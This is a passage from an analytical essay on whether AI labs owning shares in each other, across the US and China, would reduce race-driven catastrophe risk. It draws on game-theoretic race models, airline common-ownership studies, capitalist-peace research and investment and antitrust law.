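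In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms always race if the danger is low, and may either race or hold back together if it is in a middle range. A cross-holding reduces what a firm gains by getting ahead, but not what both firms earn by speeding up together. It would therefore probably help only in the middle range, where each firm may be racing just because it expects the other to. If both firms would rather race than go slowly, cross-holdings give them no reason to stop.

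*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives some idea of how much the prize matters. In a scenario with three labs and a 75% chance of catastrophe, halving the prize's share of the labs' total value cuts the risk to 48.7%. Gan did not model cross-holdings, but by the simple arithmetic above, each lab would have to own about a sixth of each of the other two to get a similar effect. If arriving first had no effect on who won the prize, the risk would still be 12%, twice what it would be under a common speed limit, because each lab would still ignore part of the danger that its speed creates. These figures depend on a deliberately alarming starting point. If the initial risk is 25%, competition for the prize explains less of the danger, so sharing the prize would help less.

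### What the airline studies found

No studies seem to have tested whether AI labs that own stakes in each other are more careful. Economists have more evidence on common ownership, in which an outside investor holds shares in several competitors, as an American fund would if it owned shares in both Anthropic and Moonshot. Snyder (2024), in *Cross-Ownership*, groups the two arrangements together because both may change how rivals compete.

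When one airline cuts its fares to win customers from another, the second usually loses more than the first gains. An investor with shares in both would rather they competed less. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017), in *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, tested this on American air routes from 2001 to 2014 and estimated that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership.

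Passenger numbers fell where common ownership rose, which doesn't fit the explanation that investors simply bought airlines whose routes were becoming more popular. Azar and colleagues also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another asset manager, Barclays Global Investors. The deal combined the two firms' airline shares, but these were such a small part of either portfolio that they can hardly have been the reason for it. Estimates from the merger suggested that common ownership raised fares by 10% to 12%.

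Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, argue that the link between common ownership and airline fares is probably spurious. The original measure combined ownership with the airlines' market shares. The link remained when they replaced only the ownership data with fake data, but disappeared when they replaced only the market shares. They also point out that at least one major airline was in bankruptcy in half of the quarters studied, when its shareholders may have had little control.

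Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2022), in *A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects”*, found a mistake in that test. When an airline left a route, the critics set its market share to zero without increasing anyone else's. If two airlines each had half of a route and one left, the shares added up to only 50%. The measure therefore moved with the number of airlines even when ownership stayed the same. After correcting this, Azar and colleagues found that changes in ownership alone did predict changes in fares. They were defending their own work, but their arithmetic is easy to check and seems right. The objection about bankruptcy is separate.

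The type of owner also matters. *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar and Vives, 2025) found that common ownership of airlines by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street was associated with lower fares, though not in every version of the test, while common ownership by other investors was associated with higher fares. The paper's explanation is that an index fund owns nearly every listed company, so it gains when cheap flights help other industries. Such a fund would lose heavily from an AI disaster that damaged the whole economy. But it would also gain if AI quickly made its other companies more productive, so it might want labs to go faster.

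The airline evidence makes it plausible that shared ownership softens competition, but it is much weaker evidence that labs would slow down. Raising a fare by 5% is a small, reversible decision, and an airline's managers may do it just by competing a little less hard. A lab that gives up the lead in AI could lose its best staff and its next funding round.

### Do capital ties keep countries at peace?

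The best-known evidence on governments is Erik Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), which found that countries with more open financial markets had fewer military disputes with each other. But Gartzke measured how freely governments let money cross their borders, not how much of each other's industry the countries owned. Countries that expect to stay at peace are also more willing to open their markets, so that expectation may explain part of the correlation.

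Gartzke, Quan Li and Charles Boehmer suggested in 2001 that open markets help prevent war mainly by making threats more informative. A government that starts a crisis frightens investors, and if it persists despite the losses, its opponent can see that it is serious and may settle without a fight. A government could show its resolve over AI in the same way, but that wouldn't give the labs any reason to be careful.

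In 1887 the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, stopped Germany's central bank from accepting Russian bonds as security for loans. Russia turned to French investors, and by 1894 France and Russia had a military alliance. Germany's diplomacy also contributed to the alliance, but the restriction helped replace Russia's financial ties to Germany with ties to France. But financial ties alone don't prevent wars. Britain and Germany did a lot of business with each other and still went to war in 1914.

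### Why the effect may be small

American investors own little of the leading Chinese labs, and many hold listed shares without a board seat. An investor with stakes in rival labs affects a lab's decisions only if its managers pay attention to what else their shareholders own. Managers may do this for a fund with 20% of the votes, but are unlikely to for one with half a percent.

Governments are a bigger problem, because they compete for security and own few of the relevant shares. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an arms race in which states value being ahead of a rival more than they value safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if they think falling behind is unacceptable. Suppose a government values the security harm from losing at 500, in addition to the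 prize of 100. A mutual 10% stake then reduces the gap between winning and losing from 600 to 580, about 3%. Armstrong and colleagues note that enmity could exceed 1, meaning that a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory, but they leave that case out of their model.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the race model, still thinks shared ownership could help. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes letting people and governments around the world, including America's rivals, buy shares in the companies that develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). He suggests this might reduce "on the margin" rivals' willingness to race, and that they might step back if the danger became overwhelmingly clear. But he expects countries like China to keep their own projects even if they invested heavily in American ones, because they couldn't count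 on being allowed to buy the best systems.

A stake also does less to weaken the incentive to race if its holder might lose it in a crisis. If a Chinese lab expected a 50% chance that Washington would confiscate its 10% stake after an American victory, it would value that stake at 5 instead of 10, and the gap between winning and losing would widen from 80 to 85. Bostrom therefore wants governments to promise not to seize such companies or force foreign shareholders to sell. The Chinese and American governments have recently moved in the opposite direction. Beijing made Meta give up Manus, and the COINS Act will make Americans sell shares in blacklisted companies.

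Investment can also speed up the race by giving labs more money. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in their model. The effect on risk depends on the number of firms. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that with only a few firms, extra resources may make the race safer because firms can afford more work on both speed and safety. Two labs could avoid speeding up the race this way by swapping newly issued shares, since neither would receive cash.

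### What kind of stake would it take, and is it legal?

To halve the gap between winning and losing, two equal labs would each need to own 25% of the other by the simple count, or a third by the fuller one. Smaller stakes would be enough if more labs took part. If six labs each owned 10% of each of the other five, the winner would keep 50 and each loser would get 10, a gap of 40. But all six would have to join, because a lab that stayed out would have as much reason to race as before.

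The stakes wouldn't need votes, board seats or access to technology, since they work through the owner's profits. They therefore fit the investment rules more easily than stakes meant to give an investor safety leverage. The US outbound rule exempts ordinary purchases of listed shares, so an American lab could probably buy a tenth of MiniMax on the Hong Kong exchange, which would have cost about $1.2 billion in July. It would have much more trouble buying a tenth of DeepSeek while DeepSeek is private, because of the bans and approval requirements on both sides.

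A Chinese lab would find it harder to buy into an American one. CFIUS could block the purchase, though if it only limited the investor's votes and access to information, the stake would still give the Chinese lab a financial interest in its rival. Price is a more basic obstacle, since a tenth of Alphabet would cost more than DeepSeek's entire valuation of about $92 billion.

Competition law could stop two labs from swapping shares even if they are in the same country. Section 7 of America's Clayton Act prohibits share purchases that may substantially lessen competition, and Dennis and colleagues note that the legal scholar Einer Elhauge has argued for using it against investors who own shares in competing firms. The act exempts shares bought solely as an investment, but labs that swapped shares to race less would struggle to claim that exemption. They would need the government to agree not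 to enforce the law, or Congress to change it.
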